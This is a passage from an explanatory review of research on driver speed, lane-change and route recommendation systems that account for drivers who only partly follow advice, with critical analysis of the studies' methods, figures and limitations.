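- σ is the reaction time, a whole number of seconds from 2 to 6.
- m is a deliberate offset, for drivers who like to go faster or slower than they are told. It is one of seven values from −7.5 to +7.5 m/s, in steps of 2.5.
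- k is wavering, a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

Suppose the recommendation rises from 6 to 8 m/s, and the driver has a reaction time of 3 seconds, an offset of −2.5 m/s and a momentary waver of 0.3 m/s. For three seconds the driver still aims for 6 − 2.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 m/s. The target then rises to 8 − 2.5 + 0.3 = 5.8 m/s, which is 2.2 m/s below the advice. If each recommendation is held for five seconds, the display changes again two seconds after the driver starts responding. A driver with a six-second reaction time would always be acting on advice that was no longer displayed.

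The simulator then moves the car towards the driver's target speed, as far as the traffic ahead allows.

### Correcting the advice

The researchers started from the kind of policy that Sridhar and Wu had trained with perfectly obedient drivers. They left this base policy unchanged and trained a second one, called a residual policy, to correct it. The residual policy takes the traffic and the base recommendation as input, then adds or subtracts up to 10 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. For the driver in the example, it might add 2 m/s to the advised 8 m/s, so the driver ends up at 7.8 m/s.

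Training a new policy from scratch caused collisions in the early stages, and took about twice as long as training a correction.

The researchers also changed the reward. The base policy's reward was the speed of the advised car alone. With the weights that Hasan and colleagues used, the new one is

R = (1/N) · Σ(vᵢ − hᵢ) + 0.5 · |change in advice|

where N is the number of cars, vᵢ is the speed of each car and hᵢ is the gap in front of it. The gap term is supposed to discourage tailgating, and the last term is supposed to encourage small, gradual changes in advice.

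As printed, neither the average-gap term nor the last term in the reward works as intended. On a closed ring, the gaps always add up to the length of the road minus the total length of the cars, so the average gap is constant and can't affect what the policy learns. The last term has a plus sign, which would reward large changes, but this is probably a misprint, since the residual policies made smaller jumps than the base policy. If the formula is otherwise accurate, the new reward differs from the old one mainly in counting every car's speed, and on a single-lane ring all the cars have similar average speeds anyway.

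A third version, the personalized residual policy, also receives an estimate of the driver's habits from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network compresses a stretch of recent driving into two numbers, and the other reconstructs the driving from them. If the reconstruction is good, the two numbers must carry useful information about how the person drives. The researchers used 100,000 simulated drives to train one autoencoder to capture reaction time and another to capture the deliberate offset.

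Some driver habits can't be observed in certain situations. Until the advice changes, a driver who takes five seconds to respond looks the same as a quick one. A driver who would like to go 5 m/s faster than advised can't do so behind a slow car, so the preference doesn't show.

### Who benefits in simulation

Hasan and colleagues judged the policies by a "congestion factor":

score = μ − log₁₀ σᵥ

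Here μ is the advised car's mean speed in metres per second and σᵥ is the standard deviation of its speed. Higher scores are better. The logarithm gives steadiness very little weight. Halving the standard deviation adds 0.3 to the score, about as much as driving 1 km/h faster.

With simulated drivers, the base policy scored 6.83, 6.56 and 6.00 at holds of 5, 7 and 10 seconds. At the same holds, the residual policy scored 7.42, 7.31 and 7.27, and the personalized policy scored 7.27, 7.15 and 7.36. The residual and personalized policies both made the advised car's speed more variable at every hold, so the whole improvement came from driving faster.

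The average also hides a large difference between drivers. This table gives the scores at the ten-second hold for each deliberate offset.

| Driver's offset (m/s) | Base | Residual | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.5 | 1.04 | 5.57 | 6.41 |
| −5 | 3.37 | 7.75 | 7.54 |
| −2.5 | 5.70 | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| 0 | 7.50 | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| +2.5 | 7.72 | 7.45 | 7.47 |
| +5 | 7.62 | 7.60 | 7.54 |
| +7.5 | 7.49 | 7.51 | 7.53 |

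The correction helps only when drivers go slower than advised. This makes sense on a ring, where a slow driver holds everyone up and a fast one soon catches up with the car ahead. But the best constant speed on this ring was 8.65 m/s (31 km/h), so a driver with an offset of −7.5 m/s would respond to ideal advice by driving at walking pace. Probably few people drive like that. If most real drivers tend to exceed a target speed, as Cho and colleagues suggest, the base policy might be good enough for them.

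Personalization added little. A policy that received the simulated driver's true reaction time and offset scored 7.34, 6.63 and 7.36, no better overall than the residual policy, which received neither. Hasan and colleagues think observing the traffic at each step already supplies most of the useful information. The earlier simulations in *PeRP* also showed a small benefit. Personalized advice raised average speed only 4% above the base policy's at a five-second hold, even though the simulated drivers had perfect reaction times and differed only in how they offset the advice.

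### Sixteen drivers on a ring

The participants were 10 men and 6 women with a mean age of about 24 and an average of five and a half years' driving experience. The researchers recruited them through flyers and emails at the university and didn't pay them.

Each participant used a simulator to drive one of 40 cars on a single-lane ring about 640 metres around. The intelligent driver model, the formula from the previous section, controlled the other 39. Each participant did nine trials, one for each combination of the three policies and holds of 5, 7 and 10 seconds, in a different random order for each person. In each trial, the participant drove without advice for 90 seconds while stop-and-go waves formed, then received advice for 200 seconds.

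A red line on the speedometer marked the recommended speed, inside a green band extending 1 m/s either side. The participant's speed turned green when within the band. The researchers asked people to follow the advice unless doing so would be unsafe. They restarted any trial that ended in a collision, which happened about 14 times.

| Hold | Policy | Mean speed (m/s) | Variation in speed (m/s) | Score | Gain over base |
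|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Base | 6.33 | 2.34 | 5.99 | |
| 5 s | Residual | 7.31 | 2.03 | 7.03 | 17% |
| 5 s | Personalized | 6.52 | 2.22 | 6.23 | 4% |
| 7 s | Base | 5.55 | 1.74 | 5.34 | |
| 7 s | Residual | 6.88 | 2.15 | 6.56 | 23% |
| 7 s | Personalized | 6.72 | 2.00 | 6.46 | 21% |
| 10 s | Base | 5.01 | 1.67 | 4.82 | |
| 10 s | Residual | 6.75 | 1.55 | 6.62 | 37% |
| 10 s | Personalized | 7.05 | 1.89 | 6.79 | 41% |

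Hasan and colleagues summarize these results as an improvement of 17% to 40%, which leaves out the personalized policy's 4% improvement at the five-second hold. The 41% at ten seconds is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the growth in the gap between the two policies from the five-second hold to the ten-second hold came from the base policy getting worse. The base policy's score fell by 1.17, while the personalized policy's rose by 0.56.

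The new policies clearly made people drive faster, but they may not have made traffic smoother. The advised car's speed varied less than under the base policy in three of the six comparisons and more in the other three. At the ten-second hold, the personalized policy had the highest score even though its drivers kept a less steady speed than those following the base policy.

The score also leaves out the other 39 cars. Their average speed can't have been very different, since nobody could overtake, but the score doesn't measure whether the drivers behind had a smoother ride. Plots of individual trials show smoother flow behind drivers who followed the residual policies. When drivers followed the base policy, the advice often replaced a traffic wave with even but slow traffic, held up behind an advised car that had a large empty space in front of it.

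A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison with driving without advice. The scores show that some advice worked better than other advice, but not that any of it worked better than none. The base policy was also a weak comparison, because it could recommend anything up to 35 m/s (126 km/h) on a road where 31 km/h was ideal. The researchers had tried a version limited to 10 m/s (36 km/h), but it failed with human drivers in their pilot study.

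The table also doesn't establish which method is best. The researchers trained five policies for each combination of method and hold, and gave participants only the best one, so each row reflects a single policy. Cho's results showed that such training runs can differ widely for no obvious reason. That variation alone might explain the residual policy's lead over the personalized one at five seconds, or its small deficit at ten.

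### Time to respond

After each trial, participants rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, where lower is better, and the system's usability on a scale from 0 to 100. They also said how likely they were to use it on a real motorway, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| Hold | Workload: base | Workload: residual | Workload: personalized | Usability: base | Usability: residual | Usability: personalized | Likely to use (all policies) |
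|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10.1 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 45.0 | 1.85 |
| 7 s | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 2.23 |
| 10 s | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 2.81 |

Hold duration had a large and statistically significant effect on workload and usability, but the choice of policy did not. Lengthening the hold from five seconds to ten cut average workload by more than a third. One participant complained that shorter holds made them "do too much in too little time". Others were annoyed that the target speed changed just as they reached it.

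This casts doubt on the five to eight seconds that Sridhar and Wu had in mind. People need that long to take over from an automated car, but they do so only occasionally, while an advised driver has to respond to message after message. Some drivers found even seven seconds stressful. Yet the residual policy scored best with five-second holds, which people liked least. Even at ten seconds, participants' average willingness to use the system was slightly below neutral.

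Participants had the lowest workload under the base policy at every hold, but they complained about it most in the interviews. Its advice to drive very slowly at a constant speed was easy to follow but irritating.

### Why drivers ignored the advice

Hasan and colleagues interviewed the participants after every trial and again at the end. All 16 said they felt very uncomfortable following advice that was too fast, and they chose to ignore it. This somewhat supports the idea that drivers can screen out a machine's mistakes, at least when the mistake is as obvious as advice to drive 80 mph in a traffic jam.

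Participants were worse at judging advice that seemed too slow. Some said they liked recommendations of 25 to 30 mph, and others preferred 30 to 35, but the best constant speed on the ring was about 19 mph. One participant objected to a recommendation of 20 mph because there were no cars in front. That recommendation was roughly right for this road. The gap ahead looks like wasted space to the driver, but it absorbs the next wave.

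Following advice to drive slowly also embarrassed participants. They felt pressure from the line of cars behind them and worried about being blamed for the jam, even though software was driving those cars. The pressure would presumably be stronger on a real road, with people sounding their horns.

Participants also disliked sudden changes in the advised speed, though they could tolerate jumps of less than about 10 mph. The base policy's advice sometimes jumped by more than 50 mph. The residual policies were better but still made jumps of more than 10 mph.

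Some policies alternated between very low and very high speeds so that a driver trying to follow both would settle somewhere in between. One participant noticed this and asked, "why doesn't it just put the bar there?" The policies probably did this because simulated drivers have no emotional reaction to advice. In simulation, a driver advised to do 60 mph just goes as fast as the car ahead allows. Hasan and colleagues recommend displaying the speed the system is aiming for, because drivers regard indirect advice as manipulation.

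Half the participants said they would ignore some or all of the advice because they had lost trust in it. A few bad recommendations could be enough to destroy that trust, even in a trial that had otherwise gone well. One person planned to disregard only the unreasonably high speeds, treating them as a hint to speed up a little. Another said a trial went very well after they decided to ignore everything on the display.

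Several participants made their own rules about when to obey:

- One checked the distance to the car ahead first. If there was plenty of room and this driver was doing 30 mph or less, they would accept advice to go faster. Otherwise they listened only to advice to slow down.
- One, who had a year or less of driving experience and had nearly crashed in an early trial, ignored every recommendation above 20 mph. By accident, this was close to the ideal speed for the ring.
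- One had learned to expect a low recommendation after a high one, and disregarded the high one in anticipation.

None of these drivers behaved like the simulated driver used to train the policies, which adds the same offset to every recommendation for the whole drive. They accepted some recommendations and rejected others, depending on the traffic and on what had happened earlier. A fixed offset might describe how people treat speed limits, but it poorly describes how they decide whether to trust a machine's advice.

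Nine participants found the speedometer display distracting, though three of them said it was a serious problem only when the advice kept changing. Turning the number green helped people follow the advice without looking down for long, but it also made the task feel like a game, and at least one participant admitted watching the colours instead of the road. Some would have preferred a simple instruction to speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and three suggested projecting the advice onto the windscreen.

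Some participants said they would use a speed advice system if someone showed them that it helped traffic or the environment. Others thought it would suit learners or people driving somewhere unfamiliar.

With only 16 people, the proportions are rough. If half of them said they would ignore advice after losing trust, the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Even if all 16 gave the same answer, one in six similar drivers could still disagree. Similar drivers here are young people around one American university who are willing to spend an hour and a half unpaid in a driving simulator, probably because they enjoy it. Older drivers may react more slowly or be less willing to learn a new display.

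The study also can't show how often people would follow the advice in daily life. These drivers had agreed to follow it, had no appointment to get to and couldn't be hurt. One said in the real world they would listen for two minutes and then stop. None of them used the system over several weeks, so we don't know whether they would have got used to it or switched it off.

### Predicting what a particular driver will do

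If drivers don't respond as the equation assumes, one remedy is to learn their responses from data. Ozkan, Chrstos and colleagues at Ohio State University did this with people instead of a simulated driver in *Modeling Driver Behavior in Speed Advisory Systems* (2025). They recorded 18 people driving a 7.4-kilometre simulated city route based on Columbus, Ohio. The simulator had a real car's cockpit on a moving platform. A display showed the driver's speed, how far it was from the target, and whether to speed up, slow down or hold steady.

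The researchers calculated a target speed in advance for each point on the route, to balance a plug-in hybrid minivan's fuel consumption against travel time rather than to smooth traffic. They asked all the drivers to follow these speeds as closely as possible.

The model predicts the car's speed and the force driving it forward. People respond to advice in complicated ways, so a straightforward linear formula in these two quantities would fit badly. The researchers instead used an approach based on the Koopman operator, which adds extra variables until a linear formula fits well enough:

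ψ(next) = A · ψ(now) + B · (advised speed)

The list ψ contains the speed, the force, and their squares, cubes and products. A and B are tables of numbers that the researchers fitted to about 3.4 hours of driving.

In a test on two drivers, the model received only the starting conditions and the advised speeds. It matched the first driver's behavior closely over the whole route. It also did well for most of the second driver's trip, but was badly wrong for about two minutes when the driver seems to have stopped paying attention to the advice.

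The researchers then updated the model every second during those two minutes, giving more weight to recent behaviour. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in predicted speed for that period.

| How far ahead | Fixed model | Updating model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 7.2 mph | 3.7 mph |
| 10 s | 10.8 mph | 5.9 mph |
| 20 s | 11.6 mph | 8.0 mph |
| 50 s | 12.6 mph | 10.5 mph |

Updating roughly halved the error at five seconds, which is about the length of a short hold. The remaining error of 3.7 mph is larger than the deviation that the green band in the Illinois study allowed on either side of the target. But this test was hard and very small, since it used the worst stretch of one person's drive.

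An adviser could use such predictions to detect that a driver has stopped responding, and then repeat the message or leave the driver alone. Ozkan and colleagues haven't built this yet. They plan to use the model to personalize advice, though the Illinois results suggest that personalization may bring only a modest benefit. Their drivers had also agreed to follow the advice, so the model was trained on many imperfect attempts to comply and perhaps very few deliberate refusals.

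### Learned speed limits on a real motorway

The nearest thing to a real-world test is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where researchers had earlier tested 100 automated vehicles. Since March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has set the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the road. Every 30 seconds, the software uses the speed and density of traffic near each sign to pick a limit between 30 and 70 mph (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*). A driver approaching a jam might pass signs showing 60, 50, 40 and then 30.

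Tennessee's transport department calls these limits "Regulatory not Advisory" (TDOT, 2023), so a driver who ignores one is breaking the law. But drivers still control their own speed, and the designers expected most of them to ignore the limits. They trained the policy on simulated traffic in which only 5% of drivers obeyed. A few obedient drivers can have a disproportionate effect because they slow the cars behind them.

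The road operators also required the posted limits to stay close to the actual speed of traffic, so that drivers could make sense of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more ambitious ways of dissipating waves. The Illinois participants were asking for much the same compromise. Drivers find advice easier to believe when it matches what they can see, but keeping to such advice means never recommending anything they would find surprising.

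The signs correctly warned of slower traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, with a false-warning rate of 1.6%. After an unexpected slowdown, the software responded within a minute on average, while reports of the slowdown took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic centre's database.

The effect on crashes is less certain. Zhang and colleagues reported a preliminary 26% reduction in crashes. With more data, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) puts the reduction at 14% when the variable limits were active, and reports a negligible change in travel times. A separate evaluation, summarized in the department's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), found 18% fewer crashes after the variable limits and lane-control signs were introduced,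 but longer trips, with the westbound average rising from 26 minutes to 32.5.

Both evaluations compare the road before and after the change. Traffic grew over the same period, and the state was also extending ramps and adding emergency lay-bys, so the signs may not fully explain why the road became safer and slower. The second evaluation listed compliance with the limits among its measures, but the published summary has no figure for it, so it is hard to say whether crashes fell because drivers obeyed the signs or because seeing a lower limit led them to expect a queue.

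## Lane and route advice for drivers who may not follow it

Kim and colleagues trained speed advice for drivers who respond late or miss the target speed. The participants in the Illinois study also ignored some recommendations on purpose, each following their own private rules. Researchers have developed a mathematical theory for choosing recommendations that work well even when people ignore some of them, and have applied versions of it to lane changes and route choice.

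### Why the best decisions can be bad advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, studied people who receive recommendations from an algorithm but make the final decision themselves. They describe adherence with a single number, θ (theta), between 0 and 1:

what the person does = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × baseline behaviour

A driver with θ = 0.7 follows each recommendation with a probability of 70%. The formula leaves out the driver's reasons.

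An invented example shows what can go wrong. A driver in the slow lane of a motorway will reach the exit in 10 minutes by staying there. The fast lane is clear, but the middle lane is about to come to a standstill. Moving into the middle lane and then immediately into the fast lane cuts the time to 6 minutes. A driver who makes the first move but not the second gets stuck and takes 20 minutes. Without advice, this driver never changes lanes.

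For a driver who always follows advice, the two-step manoeuvre is the best advice. But suppose θ is 0.5 at each step. Half the time the driver ignores the first message and takes 10 minutes. A quarter of the time they follow both messages and take 6, and a quarter of the time they follow only the first and take 20. The average is 11.5 minutes, which is worse than having no advice.

A one-step manoeuvre, such as taking a parallel road, takes 8 minutes if the driver follows the advice and 10 if they don't. The expected time in minutes is 10 + 10θ − 14θ² for the two-step advice and 10 − 2θ for the one-step advice.

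| Adherence θ | No advice | Two-step advice | One-step advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The two-step advice beats no advice only when θ is above about 0.71, and it beats the one-step advice only above about 0.86.

The trouble comes from the driver's habit of staying in lane. This works acceptably in the slow lane, where this driver normally is, but very badly in the middle lane, where the driver would never have gone without the advice.

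Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from partly following advice can be arbitrarily large. For any θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which the best advice for someone who always follows it leaves someone who only partly follows it at least that much worse off than no advice would.

Their proof uses a problem with five states. The person's habit leads to a state that gives 1 point per step forever. The advice leads to the same state by another path, with a single bonus of 0.1 points on the way. Halfway along that path, though, the person's habit would lead into a trap that takes away 1 point per step forever. The bonus is fixed, but the total loss from the trap depends on the discount factor λ (lambda), which makes each step count λ times as much as the one before. If λ is 0.5, the habit earns 0.5 points in total, always following the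 advice earns 0.55, and following it half the time earns 0.275. If λ is 0.99, following the advice half the time earns about 49 points less than the habit. This gap grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

This theorem shows that such problems exist but not how common they are. A bad lane change can't waste unlimited time, though it can cause a crash. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found smaller losses when they simulated more ordinary problems. In one about when to repair a machine, advice that assumed full adherence did up to 13% worse than the best advice for the actual θ if the operator's habit was never to repair, but at most 4% worse if the habit was more sensible. In a simplified medical problem, the largest loss ranged from 6.5% to almost nothing, again depending on the habit.

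### Choosing advice for an unreliable driver

The best advice for a given θ is no harder to calculate than the best decisions for an obedient driver. The trick is to treat the driver's unreliability as part of the road. In an ordinary decision problem, moving right might succeed 90% of the time because the gap sometimes closes. It makes no mathematical difference if the move fails because the driver ignored the message. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore replace each action with the action of recommending it:

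value of recommending an action = θ × (value of that action) + (1 − θ) × (value of the baseline action)

Standard methods can solve the resulting problem. In the motorway example with θ = 0.5, the calculation starts with the last decision and works backwards. From the middle lane, the best advice is to continue into the fast lane, which gives an expected time of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 minutes. From the slow lane, recommending the move to the middle lane gives 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5 minutes. Recommending the parallel road is better, at 9 minutes.

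If the assumed θ and baseline behaviour are accurate, advice chosen like this can't do worse on average than no advice, because the system can always recommend what the driver would do anyway. Higher adherence never makes the result worse, which isn't true of advice designed for an obedient driver. In the motorway example, a driver who follows 25% of the two-step advice does worse than one who follows none of it.

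The best advice changes in jumps as θ rises, as it does at 0.86 in the example. When adherence is close enough to full, the best advice is always the same as for an obedient driver. In the example, the one-step advice beats no advice at every θ above zero. This contradicts, as a general claim, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's remark that the best advice is just the driver's habit when θ is close to zero.

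They prove that when θ is uncertain, the safest plan is to assume its lowest plausible value. If the motorway driver's θ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95, the system should therefore recommend the one-step manoeuvre. This caution adds about 1.2 minutes if θ turns out to be 0.95.

For isolated decisions, θ doesn't affect which advice is best. If a driver who ignores a message only misses its benefit, with no effect on what happens next, the best decision is also the best advice. The theory therefore matters most for manoeuvres with several steps.

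It also depends on how drivers disobey. The formula assumes that a driver decides separately whether to follow each message, with the same probability each time. A driver might instead decide once, at the start, whether to trust the system for the whole manoeuvre. With such drivers, the two-step advice is better than the one-step advice at any level of adherence. If half of them follow both steps and half follow neither, the two-step advice takes 8 minutes on average instead of 11.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave the case of random but consistent drivers open, but they show that their method gives the best protection against a driver who disobeys at the worst possible moments, as long as adherence never falls below θ.

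Their model allows θ to differ between situations, or between mild and drastic recommendations. It doesn't predict how θ changes as a driver gains or loses trust, and they suspect that solving that problem exactly would be impractical.

The most encouraging real-world evidence they cite comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where software tells workers which size of box to use. Researchers changed the recommendations that workers seemed likely to overrule. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The changes followed a rule of thumb and didn't use the θ model, but the results support the basic idea of adjusting advice to account for people who may not follow it.

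### Advice on changing lanes

In *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos (2025) used the same model of adherence in a system that recommends moving left, moving right or staying in the lane. The system observes the position, speed and lane of the driver's car and of five others: the car ahead, and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the lanes on either side. Its reward includes penalties for straying from a desired speed, getting too close to other vehicles, changing lanes for no benefit, and staying behind slow traffic when a faster lane is free.

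The system starts without knowing θ and estimates it by counting. After n recommendations with an estimate of θ̂, the next one gives

new θ̂ = (n × θ̂ + 1) / (n + 1) if the driver follows it

new θ̂ = (n × θ̂) / (n + 1) if the driver doesn't

A driver who has followed 12 of 20 recommendations has an estimated θ of 0.60. Following the next one raises it to 13/21, or 0.62.

Counting how often drivers follow advice would be harder in a real car. If the system recommends keeping to the lane and the driver does so, they may have followed the advice or ignored it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that such cases provide no information about adherence. A system that counts them as successes will overestimate θ, which is more dangerous than underestimating it because it leads to advice that works only if the driver follows it.

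The system learns what to recommend through Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. After every step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate towards

reward + λ × (value of the best next action)

Sun and colleagues change this to

reward + λ × [θ̂ × (value of the best next action) + (1 − θ̂) × (value of the baseline next action)]

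In the motorway example, the ordinary formula gives the middle lane a value of 6 minutes, because it assumes that the driver will make the second move. With θ̂ = 0.5, the new formula gives 13 minutes. The new formula also needs the driver's baseline behaviour as an input. Sun and colleagues supplied this themselves, but a system in a real car would have to learn it.

The system was trained and tested on 300 metres of four-lane freeway in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car starts in the leftmost lane, where other traffic is merging, and the road ends at a junction where the two right-hand lanes lead only to the right. The simulated driver follows each recommendation with 50% probability. Otherwise the driver stays behind the car in front until traffic slows enough, then moves into a free neighbouring lane, choosing at random if both are free.

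| | No advice | Ordinary learning | Adherence-aware learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 23.5 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Travel time (seconds) | 38.83 | 35.05 | 34.65 |
| Penalty for pointless lane changes | 29.5 | 22.7 | 3.3 |
| Penalty for getting too close | 150.8 | 198.6 | 179.2 |

Adherence-aware advice made the trip about 11% faster than no advice. Ordinary learning achieved nearly all of that gain, and allowing for adherence saved only another 0.4 seconds. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the results varied, so those 0.4 seconds could be due to chance. They also report a 31% increase in total reward over ordinary learning, but that figure means little because they had shifted all the rewards, and a different shift would have changed it.

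The clearest benefit is that pointless lane changes nearly disappeared. However, both kinds of advice made the car get too close to other vehicles more often than it did without advice. The penalty for getting too close was 19% higher with adherence-aware advice. If that reflects a real increase in danger, gaining four seconds does not justify it.

In one simulated situation, the ordinary advice was to stay in the current lane, but the driver disobeyed and moved left into a jam. The adherence-aware system recommended moving right instead. From there, a driver who later ignored a message was less likely to end up in the jam.

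The simulated driver still accepts or rejects recommendations at random. Unlike the drivers in the Illinois study, it is as likely to reject an excellent recommendation as a reckless one, and it never loses trust after a bad experience. Sun and colleagues used the same 50% adherence for training and testing, so the results don't show what happens when θ changes during a trip. They also assume that the driver and the system share a goal, which is reasonable when the goal is to get one car through traffic quickly but wouldn't hold if the system were trying to help everyone else.

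### Learning from private records of what drivers did

Some drivers may respond to unwelcome advice by doing something they wouldn't have done without it. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) allow for this by learning how often each recommendation leads to each possible action.

Ma and colleagues use the example of a car travelling at 23 m/s, 35 metres behind another at the same speed. The system can recommend one of five accelerations, and a formula gives each a loss that depends on speed, spacing and comfort. They invented the drivers' responses. At 45% adherence, a driver advised to speed up gently does so 45% of the time but brakes at 1 m/s² almost 39% of the time. The table shows the average loss under these responses, where lower is better.

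| Recommended acceleration (m/s²) | Full adherence | 80% adherence | 45% adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.916 |
| +0.5 | 0.820 | 0.894 | 1.023 |
| +1 | 0.892 | 0.950 | 1.051 |

The best decision is to speed up gently, but at 45% adherence the best advice is to hold the current speed. So adherence can change the best advice even for a single decision, if what drivers do when they disobey depends on what the system recommended. Real drivers may not react this perversely.

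To learn such responses, a system needs records of what people did, which they may not want to share. In Ma's scheme, a trusted server keeps the records and adds random noise to each one before sending it. The system corrects for the average effect of the noise, estimates the loss from each recommendation, and then requests more records for recommendations whose estimated loss is low or uncertain.

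This is a form of differential privacy, which measures protection with a number ε (epsilon). Apart from a small allowance for exceptions, altering one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Ma and colleagues show that their method beats advice that ignores adherence, but they ran that comparison with the least noise they tested. With that little noise, ε was 15.6 at 45% adherence, which allows a factor of nearly six million and so guarantees practically no privacy. The most noise they tested lowered ε to 0.45, a factor of about 1.6, but made the advice worse.

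The simulation also used 3.2 million synthetic records for each of the five recommendations, all for one traffic situation. A real system would need to cover many situations, probably with far fewer records of each. It might not need any records if drivers followed its advice often enough. When the researchers assumed that drivers disobey at most 10% of the time, the system could identify speeding up gently as the best advice without any records.

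### When the best route for traffic is slower for the driver

Route advice often involves a conflict of interest. In another invented example, 1,000 drivers travel into a city each morning. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The main road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If each driver chooses the faster route, the main road fills until it also takes 20 minutes and saves no one any time.

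Sending 500 drivers each way gives the lowest average. The main road then takes 15 minutes, the ring road still takes 20, and the average falls to 17.5. But each driver on the ring road could save five minutes by ignoring the advice. If they all did, everyone's trip would take 20 minutes again. Taking turns would be fair, since each driver would average 17.5 minutes over time, but drivers would still be tempted to ignore the advice every other morning, when it sent them to the ring road.

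*Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) also notes that routing for the good of the whole network can give some people longer journeys than others making the same trip, so the system has to motivate them to accept the slower route.

In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) designed a three-stage system that recommends routes on the assumption that some drivers will refuse them.

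First, it calculates how many cars should be on each road to minimize everyone's total travel time. It uses a standard formula for congestion:

travel time = time on an empty road × [1 + 0.15 × (flow / capacity)⁴]

A road at full capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long.

Second, it predicts the probability that each driver will accept each route, using a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Bang and colleagues trained the forest on 200 days of simulated records, including each driver's origin and destination and the length of the route. The forest was about 86% accurate at predicting whether drivers would comply.

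Third, it recommends one route to each driver so as to minimize

Σ |target number of cars − expected number of cars|

where the sum covers every road. In the two-road example, suppose only 60% of drivers accept the ring road, while everyone accepts the main road. The system should then recommend the ring road to about 833 drivers, so that about 500 take it. Nothing in the formula requires the system to share detours fairly, so it could keep sending the most obliging drivers the long way round.

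The researchers tested the system on a grid of 16 junctions. The simulated drivers weighed risk, travel time and tolls, and were reluctant to leave the recommended route. The table shows total travel time as a percentage of what it would be if every driver followed the advice.

| Scenario | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| Every driver follows the advice | 100% |
| System knows each driver's true adherence | 102.4% |
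| System predicts adherence | 102.5% |
| System assumes perfect adherence, but drivers sometimes refuse | 102.7% |
| Drivers choose selfishly, with no advice | 176.9% |

Route advice made a very large difference, but predicting whether drivers would follow it added little. Bang and colleagues expect prediction to help more on complex networks with more varied drivers. They may be right, but each driver here makes only one choice, so ignoring the advice doesn't interrupt a manoeuvre. With many drivers, some departures from the plan probably also cancel out.

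The system assumes that a driver who refuses a route is equally likely to take any of the others. Ma and colleagues object that the probability of each alternative matters when some are worse than others. A driver who refuses a detour will probably take the fast, crowded road that the detour was meant to relieve.

The 42% cut in total travel time compared with selfish driving is also unlikely to carry over to a real city. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice*, which used a large real road network, puts the saving at only 3.6% if everyone follows the advice. People already spread out to avoid traffic, which leaves less for advice to improve.

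### Whether drivers accept detours

Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, compared what drivers said they would do with what they did. In a survey, 66 people from Helsinki and Amsterdam imagined a 20-minute commute and chose the longest detour they would accept for safety, lower emissions or a more liveable city. In every version of the question, more than 93% said they would accept some detour.

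Of these people, 36 then used a TomTom navigation app that showed the fastest route beside a slower one avoiding school zones or certain neighbourhoods. They took the slower route on 47% of trips in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam figure comes from only eight people and 29 trips. Even when the detour added no more than 10% to the journey, adherence was about 60%, far below the 98% in the survey.

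Compliance of about half may still be higher than some would expect. Drivers in Helsinki who took the slower route added an average of 3.7 minutes to a trip that would have taken about 22. The app gave them no payment, only a thank-you on arrival.

The general public might not do the same. The participants had volunteered for a study of socially responsible driving. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they normally chose routes from their own knowledge without a navigation app, and such people might never see the advice. The trial also didn't record which route each driver would have taken without the app, so some who appeared to follow the advice may have been going that way anyway. And protecting a school is a more appealing reason for a detour than saving strangers a few seconds each. Vosough and Roncoli cite an earlier field experiment on relieving congestion in the Dutch city of Enschede,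 where adherence was 31%.

The length of a detour may matter less than expected. In the Enschede experiment, 13 drivers explained why they had refused a detour, and only 3 of them cited the extra time, though the detours were all between two and seven minutes.

Payment might make drivers more willing to take detours. Only 6% of the survey's respondents said they would accept a detour of up to eight minutes for a more liveable city without a reward, but 33% said they would for one euro. Points worth two euros had about the same effect as one euro in cash. But the survey answers were much too optimistic about unpaid detours, and the app trial didn't test payments. A reward might also encourage extra car trips, as Vosough and Roncoli acknowledge.

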